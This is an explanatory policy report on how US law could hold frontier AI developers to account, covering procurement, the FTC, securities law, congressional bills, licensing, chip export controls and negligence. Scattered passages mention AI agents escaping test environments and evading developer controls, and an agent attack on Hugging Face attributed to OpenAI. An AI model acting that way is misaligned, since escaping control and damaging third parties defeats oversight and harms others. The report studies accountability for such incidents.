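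On September 29, President Trump signed an accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but a court cannot enforce a moral obligation.

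The companies have since agreed to deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each is supposed to form a safety monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are any standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. Journalists can still check whether the companies met the hiring deadline by asking each one on January 1 who its auditor is.

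### Procurement terms

A federal agency can put safety conditions in its contract with an AI developer. For example, it could require the developer to report any loss of control within a day or to let the agency test each new version. If the developer broke a condition, the agency could end the contract.

Lying about compliance could cost the developer much more. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Suppose an agency pays $40 million for a model because the developer falsely certified that outsiders had tested it. If a court treated the whole payment as the loss, the damages would be $120 million. An employee who knew about the lie could sue on the government's behalf and would normally receive 15% to 30% of any money recovered. The Justice Department has used the Act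 against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity, but apparently not against a frontier developer over a safety claim.

So far the administration has shown more interest in other procurement conditions. An executive order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" terms to its AI contracts, which led to the dispute with Anthropic.

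### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop both restrictions. When it did not, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

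The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or spy on them, but only after finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 of title 41 lets the heads of federal agencies exclude risky suppliers from a wider range of purchases. Challenges to orders under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

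On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the section 3252 designation and Trump's order to the agencies while Anthropic's case continued. Lin found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, which would violate the First Amendment, and had probably exceeded its powers under the statute.

On April 8, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during a war. It also agreed to hear the case quickly. Under the two orders, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts while other agencies could keep buying from the company. Both orders were interim and did not settle whether a US company's contract terms can make it a supply-chain risk. Contractors would be safer checking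 both dockets before relying on either order.

The dispute shows that exclusion can hurt a developer far more than the loss of one contract, because companies that sell to the Pentagon may also stop using the developer's products. But the government was punishing Anthropic for keeping a restriction, not for breaking a safety promise. A future administration could use the same power against a developer with poor security. The statutes would fit that case better, because stolen or sabotaged models are close to what Congress had in mind. The administration could not use the power against a developer that has no federal business, either directly or through contractors.

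### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

If a developer advertised that an independent auditor checks its safety controls but had never hired one, the FTC would have a good case, because a hospital choosing between two models might well care about that claim. The FTC would have a harder case over a false sentence about bioweapons deep in a system card, because the company could argue that no ordinary customer read it or chose the product because of it. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is more useful there, since it does not require anyone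 to have relied on the statement.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It instead obtains an order, often by agreement, and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. An order requiring a developer to describe its safety tests accurately could therefore matter more than the original case, because the FTC could seek penalties for later false descriptions.

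The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company, xAI and others to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. But it does not appear to have brought a case over a developer's claims about catastrophic risk. Its willingness to bring AI cases also depends on who runs it. In December 2025 it set aside an order it had obtained a year earlier against Rytr, an AI writing service.

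### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so the government could make factories put military orders first during the Korean War. It also lets the president collect information from companies about their ability to supply the national defense.

President Biden used this second power in an October 2023 executive order that required frontier developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the results of safety tests and how they protected model weights. By January 2024, the White House said the Commerce Department was using the Act to compel these reports. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished a permanent rule. The order is still the best precedent for federal accountability without a new statute, because a president could again require companies to submit similar reports.

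In February 2026, Hegseth also threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions, but he chose the supply-chain designation instead. It is doubtful that the threat would have worked. Under the Act, the government can make a company accept its order and fill it before others, but Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a model without restrictions. A retrained Claude would have been even further from what the company sold.

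The penalty may not deter a determined developer. Willfully refusing an order is a crime, but the maximum fine is $10,000. Executives may take the possible year in prison more seriously. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so an official has to check that the relevant section is in force.

### What developers tell investors

Securities law may be the most expensive federal law for a developer to break. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Rule 10b-5 prohibits false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to private companies as well as public ones. The SEC or an investor normally has to prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

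The rules for a public share offering are stricter. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a material false statement or omission in the registration document without proving that the company knew about it. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 and amended it in November to say it had met its threshold for automated AI research. If its shares go on sale under that document, section 11 will apply to its description of its safety practices.

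Suppose investors buy 50 million shares at $100 each. The company then admits that it concealed a serious loss of control, and the price falls to $80. The investors lose $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The company could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

Phrasing a claim as an opinion or a forecast gives a company only limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if it omits facts about how the company formed it. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" could therefore be misleading if the company had never tested them. The statutory protection for forecasts does not apply to a company's first public offering.

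Companies also take a legal risk when they describe a past event to investors as a mere possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company for warning about possible security problems without disclosing one it had already found in its Google+ social network. The company later settled for $350 million. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it told investors that its agents "could" escape a test environment when they already had.

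The SEC has fined small investment firms for exaggerating their use of AI, but does not appear to have penalized a frontier developer over a safety claim. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the agency that OpenAI's employment agreements broke SEC rules by discouraging staff from reporting to regulators. No public penalty seems to have followed.

These laws protect investors, which limits their use for safety. A developer that accurately describes a danger can keep creating it and still comply. If a safety failure harms the public without affecting the share price, investors have little basis to sue.

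### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, and a bipartisan House group released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
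|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Commerce Department regulator | New Commerce Department regulator | New Commerce Department regulator |
| Before release | No general approval requirement | The regulator must approve the model | The model must meet government safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
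| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders available early |

None of the three would displace stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the lightest proposal. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July version would create an under secretary of commerce to license the verification organizations and set minimum requirements for what company frameworks contain. Those requirements would not limit how dangerous a model may be, and the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards.

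The bill's incident reporting could still be a large improvement on California's. The summary lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident and, unlike SB 53, does not mention death or injury. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The July bill text, also from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines catastrophic risk using the same minimums for casualties and damage as California's law.

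Schiff argued in September for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal approvals into a licensing system.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and could require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

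The draft also has the most ambitious approach to liability: it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under this rule, Hugging Face might have to prove only that OpenAI's agents had done the damage, not that OpenAI was careless. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, relies mainly on audits, reports and orders from the regulator.

The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the president signed the bill. If that happened in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the under secretary 180 days for each of three main sets of rules. A licensing system like the MONITOR Act's also takes time to set up, because somebody has to hire staff, choose tests and approve evaluators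 before the first application arrives.

#### When the government could block a model

A statutory power to block models could be weaker than the powers the government already has. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that included such a power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

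Hashim writes that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). That seems right if the bill's test replaced the government's other powers. In June, officials blocked two Anthropic models without having to prove anything like an imminent catastrophe. But developers also need to know in advance what would justify a ban, and the standard doesn't have to be an "imminent" risk. Congress could instead let officials block a model when its developer has failed to show that specified safeguards work. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

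#### The chances of passing

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both houses from January, which should help Trahan and Schiff, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

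### Should a model need a license?

Licensing proposals predate the recent incidents. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body in 2023. Their 2025 bill would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy program, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

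The case for licensing starts from the fact that some harm is irreversible. A fine can't recall a virus or delete every copy of a model's weights. A licensing requirement blocks release until the developer, which has the best evidence, shows that its model is safe enough. Without one, the government has to find the danger itself and act quickly, usually with less information. A coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) argues that experience has shown technology companies cannot set their own safety rules.

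Supporters of a licensing statute can also argue that the United States already has a kind of licensing, since OpenAI waited for the government's approval before launching GPT-5.6 broadly. A statute could give developers published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right to appeal, none of which they can count on now.

The case against licensing is that nobody knows how to do it well. Anthropic has found that its own tests often cannot establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analyzes a policy framework that expects the use of AI to speed up AI development to create challenges that "existing institutions are not equipped to address", and a new licensing office might be no better equipped. Without reliable tests, a regulator would have to approve models on weak evidence or hold them back indefinitely. Such approvals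 might be worse than none, because customers and courts could treat them as proof of safety. Delays would keep useful products off the market and favor the companies that can afford to wait.

A license required only for public release would also not have covered the model chiefly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, which was unreleased. If approval were slow, developers might keep their best models private for longer and use them to build the next ones. The SAFE AI Act deals with this better because it would also require tests before internal use.

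A government could also use licensing to retaliate against a company. An administration that tried to exclude Anthropic from government business over a contract dispute might refuse it a license, which would harm the company far more. Judge Lin's ruling suggests that courts would resist open retaliation, but retaliation would be hard to prove if the regulator could point to an ambiguous test result.

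How the costs compare depends mostly on the worst outcomes. Ignoring other benefits and costs, a license is worthwhile if:

chance of catastrophe × share of catastrophes that testing prevents × cost of catastrophe > cost of delay

Suppose approval delays a launch by a month at a cost of $500 million, and testing would prevent half of all catastrophes. For a $1 billion disaster, licensing would break even only if the disaster were otherwise certain. For a $10 trillion pandemic, licensing would be worthwhile if the chance of the pandemic were above 1 in 10,000. People who consider such a chance realistic should favor licensing even if the tests are mediocre, but anyone who thinks the tests would catch almost nothing should oppose it, however great the danger.

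Licensing seems easier to justify for the few most capable models, provided the law covers internal use and gives developers a quick appeal to a court. Congress would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the office were understaffed, treating a missed deadline as approval would let dangerous models through, while treating it as refusal could stop every launch. A short extension that the regulator must justify to a judge would be better than either.

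## Enforcing export controls on chips and models

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a federal license to send the most advanced AI chips to China, though developers need none to release a model in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the chip controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Export controls restrict who may obtain hardware or technology, but they don't impose safety duties on domestic developers. If OpenAI buys 100,000 chips for a data center in Texas, export law doesn't authorize BIS to ask how the company tests the models it trains there, or whether it can stop an AI agent that escapes its control.

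### How BIS decides

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act covers exports from the United States, later shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so a sale between two companies in Malaysia can break US law. BIS can issue rules under the Act without first asking for public comment.

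An exporter has to check four things to find out whether it needs a license:

- **The item.** The Commerce Control List gives every controlled product a number. Advanced AI chips are under 3A090 and computers that contain them are under 4A090.
- **The destination.** The same chip may need a license for China but not for Germany.
- **The recipient.** The Entity List names companies and other organizations that need a license to receive goods that others can buy freely.
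- **The use.** Some uses, such as weapons development, require a license even if the item and the buyer normally would not.

The Entity List is easy to evade if a listed company can buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended it to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put that change on hold in November. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, so exporters need to check whether BIS has renewed it.

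When a company applies for a license, BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State. For some exports it applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it will refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. For others it decides case by case. It can attach conditions to a license, and its officers can visit the buyer before delivery, or afterward to check that the goods are where they should be.

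### What needs a license now

| Transaction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, sent from the US to users in China | License needed, decided case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions |
| More powerful chips sent to China | License needed, presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips for a Chinese company's operations in another country | License needed, presumption of denial |
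| Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License needed, except for companies with US headquarters or a US parent |
| Advanced chips for a foreign data center that will supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | License needed, decided case by case |
| Model weights | No general license requirement |

The rows on Chinese companies' foreign operations and on data centers also apply to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

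BIS opened the case-by-case route for the H200 in January 2026. Chips qualify if their total processing performance is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below a set limit. Total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H200 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and does not qualify.

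The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples of the chips. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to US customers. The sales also carry a 25% tariff (Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*).

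A Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by taking delivery outside China, for example in Dubai. BIS has required a license for such sales since November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. BIS reminded exporters of this in guidance on May 31, 2026, because some might have thought the requirement had lapsed when the agency stopped enforcing a later rule.

BIS added the five countries in the fourth row in November because it considers chips more likely to reach China from them than from most other countries. The rule that added them also restored license requirements for several other groups of countries (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

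### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips they could not buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data center operator in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that a company in Shanghai was not allowed to receive, and let that company train models on them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, Introl reports.

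BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrowed the gap. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order instructs agencies to do.) An exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked to work as one. A data center that starts supplying that much after receiving the chips also needs a license.

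Twelve million points is about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The limit therefore leaves Chinese companies enough capacity to run models and train modest ones, but not to train a large frontier model in one place. A company could rent just under the limit from each of ten unrelated data centers, but training one model across all ten would be much harder.

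Data centers that were already supplying more than the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shop or social network shows its users. This exemption may be difficult to police because the operator would have to detect whether a customer who rented 5,000 chips to recommend videos was using some of them to train a language model.

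### Model weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list, as entry 4E091. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the entry for weights. No general rule now requires a developer to get a license before sending a frontier model's weights abroad. Weights that a developer releases publicly are usually outside the export rules anyway.

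The government can still act against a particular model, as it did in June with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. That action was unusual because most foreign customers use Anthropic's models over the internet and never receive the weights. According to Wiley, BIS has historically held that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export if they cannot download it. A developer could cite that position to challenge a similar order. Anthropic tightened its safeguards instead of challenging the order, so export law did improve safety, but only because officials were willing to bargain over foreign access. Export law would not have required the same safeguards for a model that Anthropic used only in the United States.

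### Penalties

BIS can impose a civil penalty through its own administrative process, without first winning a lawsuit. The maximum for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (BIS's *Penalties*). The dollar amount normally rises with inflation each year, but the government made no adjustment for 2026 because a shutdown had interrupted the price data (Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*).

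Suppose an exporter diverts a $40 million shipment of chips to China:

2 × $40 million = $80 million

The maximum penalty is $80 million because that figure is far above the fixed amount. The fixed amount sets the maximum only for transactions below about $187,000. For a single $100,000 server, the maximum would be $374,474, nearly four times the server's price.

If the exporter made a profit of $20 million on the $40 million shipment, the maximum penalty would deter it whenever the chance of being penalized was above one in four. Export penalties deter more strongly than SB 53's fixed maximum because they increase with the value of the sale.

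Criminal penalties for a willful violation go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. But for a large company, the worst outcome is probably an order denying its export privileges, because the order also bars other businesses from taking part in any export transaction with it. BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company, if the order is needed to prevent an imminent or continuing violation. After certain criminal convictions, a denial can last ten years.

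### From a shipment to a fine

Applied Materials, a US company that makes chipmaking equipment, paid the maximum penalty in 2026. Its case concerned that equipment, not AI chips, but the same law and penalties apply to both.

In December 2020, BIS put the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List. Over the next two years, Applied Materials sent equipment from the United States to its subsidiary in South Korea, which did further work on it and shipped it to China without a license. In 2022, federal prosecutors subpoenaed the company about its shipments to China.

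The main legal question was whether the work in South Korea had turned the equipment into a Korean product. Customs law sometimes treats a product as coming from the country where a company last transformed it. BIS rejected that reasoning for export controls and concluded that the equipment was still American when it left South Korea, so US reexport rules applied (Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*).

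On February 11, 2026, BIS announced a settlement of about $252.5 million, twice the value of the shipments. It was the second-highest penalty BIS had ever imposed, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The company also had to accept audits and a suspended denial order, under which it could lose its export privileges if it breaks the settlement's terms.

BIS rarely demands the full amount, so the case should worry other exporters. But more than three years passed between the subpoena and the penalty, and the equipment was in China throughout. A chip shipped today could help train several generations of models before its seller paid a penalty.

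Criminal cases over AI chips can move faster. On December 8, 2025, prosecutors in Texas unsealed a case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China (Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*). One businessman had already pleaded guilty. At roughly $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

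Applied Materials shipped the equipment through its own subsidiary. It is harder to hold a chipmaker responsible when an independent customer diverts its products. Congress is now examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, diverted chips it bought from Nvidia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, and told its chairman, Tim Scott, that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

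Nvidia maintains that it complied with the law. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed the company had never supplied restricted chips to a customer that "it believed was diverting" them to China or would later do so. He did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, but promised to keep investigating.

Under the export regulations, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes awareness that it is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately ignores the facts. Nvidia could therefore have believed that Megaspeed was honest and still have had enough warning to be liable. Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers and getting the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". An investigator would want to know when Nvidia first had such doubts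 and what it shipped afterwards.

Investigators also have to separate two suspicions about Megaspeed. One is that it sent chips to China, which would have required a license. The other, described in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), is that it sold Chinese companies remote access to chips elsewhere. Before November, BIS's published position was that remote access alone was not an export. The new rule nevertheless contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal, so companies may dispute them in court.

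Senators from both parties were skeptical. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public by saying earlier that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang answered that his statement "was not a lie". Senators also asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denied sharing confidential information with the executive and said he had not believed the suspicion at the time.

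The committee can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine Nvidia. BIS or the Justice Department would have to bring a case. The committee is also seeking testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, and has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### Finding the chips

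BIS has few people to look for diverted chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 paper for the think tank CNAS, noted that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer can visit only a small fraction of the region's data centers, and an operator with notice of a visit can move or borrow equipment. The November rule gives BIS more work, since it must now consider license applications for five more countries and find out who is renting computing power inside foreign data centers.

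Chips that report their own location would make export controls easier to enforce. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location and would require exporters to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of signs of diversion.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 800 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 400 kilometers of the server. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. The chip also needs a secret key that is hard to copy,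 because otherwise another computer near the server could answer in its place.

Nvidia has developed its own tracking technology, Fleet Intelligence, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company has deployed it. If customers can decline to use it, smugglers will decline, so a legal requirement would cover chips that voluntary tracking would miss. Some foreign buyers may not want chips that an American company can track. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about tracking in July 2025.

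Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using a chip. If a company in Shanghai rents 5,000 chips in Johor, the check will correctly show that they are all in Malaysia. To enforce the new limit on remote access, BIS needs the data center's customer records and a way to find out who owns newly incorporated customers.

### China's draft controls

China is preparing its own export controls. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalog, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-affiliated newspaper Global Times.

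The proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Companies could still export restricted technologies with a license.

China's draft AI export rules would apply when a company deploys a model overseas that contains restricted technology, but not when foreign customers use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and provides for simpler licensing of future open-source exports. A German company that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model could therefore keep using it, but a Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted, unpublished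 model in a German data center.

The public could comment until November 15, after which the ministries will issue a final version. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics says a duty to register exports applies immediately, even to exports already under way (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026)).

The Chinese government gives "misuse and abuse" of technology as a reason for the controls (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). It also describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Like the American controls, the proposals govern who may receive a technology. They would not require Chinese developers to test a model before using it in China.

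### Do the controls work?

US export controls have not kept advanced chips out of China. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one data center, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

Export controls can be useful without stopping every shipment. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in 2024, more than three times the median estimate of the number smuggled into China. Smuggled chips also tend to be scattered among many buyers, who pay extra for them and can't easily get them repaired. Introl, which installs data center equipment, says the data suggest that the controls have widened the gap in computing power between the United States and China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee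 on China, expects the November rule to "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

Huang argues that the United States benefits when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. Critics of the controls add that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, giving Huawei money to improve its chips. The administration accepts part of this argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS).

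That policy makes the case for strict enforcement harder to understand. If Nvidia ships 600,000 H200s to American customers, the 50% cap would let it apply to sell as many as 300,000 to China, more than twice the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024. BIS's decisions on a few license applications would then matter more than catching every smuggler. Unlike smuggling, licensed sales would at least let BIS know who had bought the chips and set conditions on their use.

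Better algorithms also weaken the controls over time. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a Chinese developer with the same methods could match them without an enormous stock of chips. It would still need many chips to run them for millions of customers, or as thousands of agents doing research. The controls are therefore better at limiting how much a rival can do with advanced AI than at keeping it from building advanced models.

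## Suing a developer under general law

General law applies to AI developers of every size, but courts developed its main claims for things like cars, factories and misleading advertisements.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | What is hard with AI | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused harm | Showing what a careful developer would have done | Damages |
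| Product liability | A defective product injured someone | Whether software is a product | Damages |
| Consumer protection | A business deceived people or treated them unfairly | Showing that a safety claim was false | Penalties and injunctions |
| Public nuisance | The defendant substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares | Showing that the danger continues | An order to end the nuisance |

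### Negligence

A developer owes reasonable care to anyone its activities could foreseeably harm, including people who have never used its models. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, developers already face considerable liability under this rule if they carelessly build, store or release a system that injures people or damages property.

Reasonable care does not mean preventing every accident. Courts weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of further precautions, as the newsletter fathomai explains. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. If a precaution would remove the risk, leaving it out is negligent when:

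cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a company can isolate its test network for $2 million. Without isolation, there is a 5% chance that its agents will escape and do $100 million of damage. The expected harm is $5 million, so the company should pay for the isolation. If the chance were only 1%, the expected harm would be $1 million and the company could reasonably decline.

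Autonomous agents have no long accident record from which to estimate that chance, and the companies hold most of the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance.

A court can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes a broader "malfunction doctrine". If a model does something closely resembling a crime, the injured person could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Hugging Face could rely on the break-in itself. The doctrine seems fair because the developer has the logs and can use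 them to defend itself, but courts do not appear to have adopted it for AI.

Foreseeability is often easier to prove. The plaintiff usually has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. A company that has published a danger threshold for cyberattacks would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable. Since January 2026, California has also barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

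How hard it is to prove causation depends heavily on the kind of case. Plaintiffs can use logs to trace an agent's attack to the company running it. But if a criminal builds a weapon after consulting a model, textbooks and a friend, the victims must show that the model's help made a real difference. If somebody else had removed the model's safeguards, the original developer would blame that person. Lior thinks frontier laboratories should often bear primary responsibility, but companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share.

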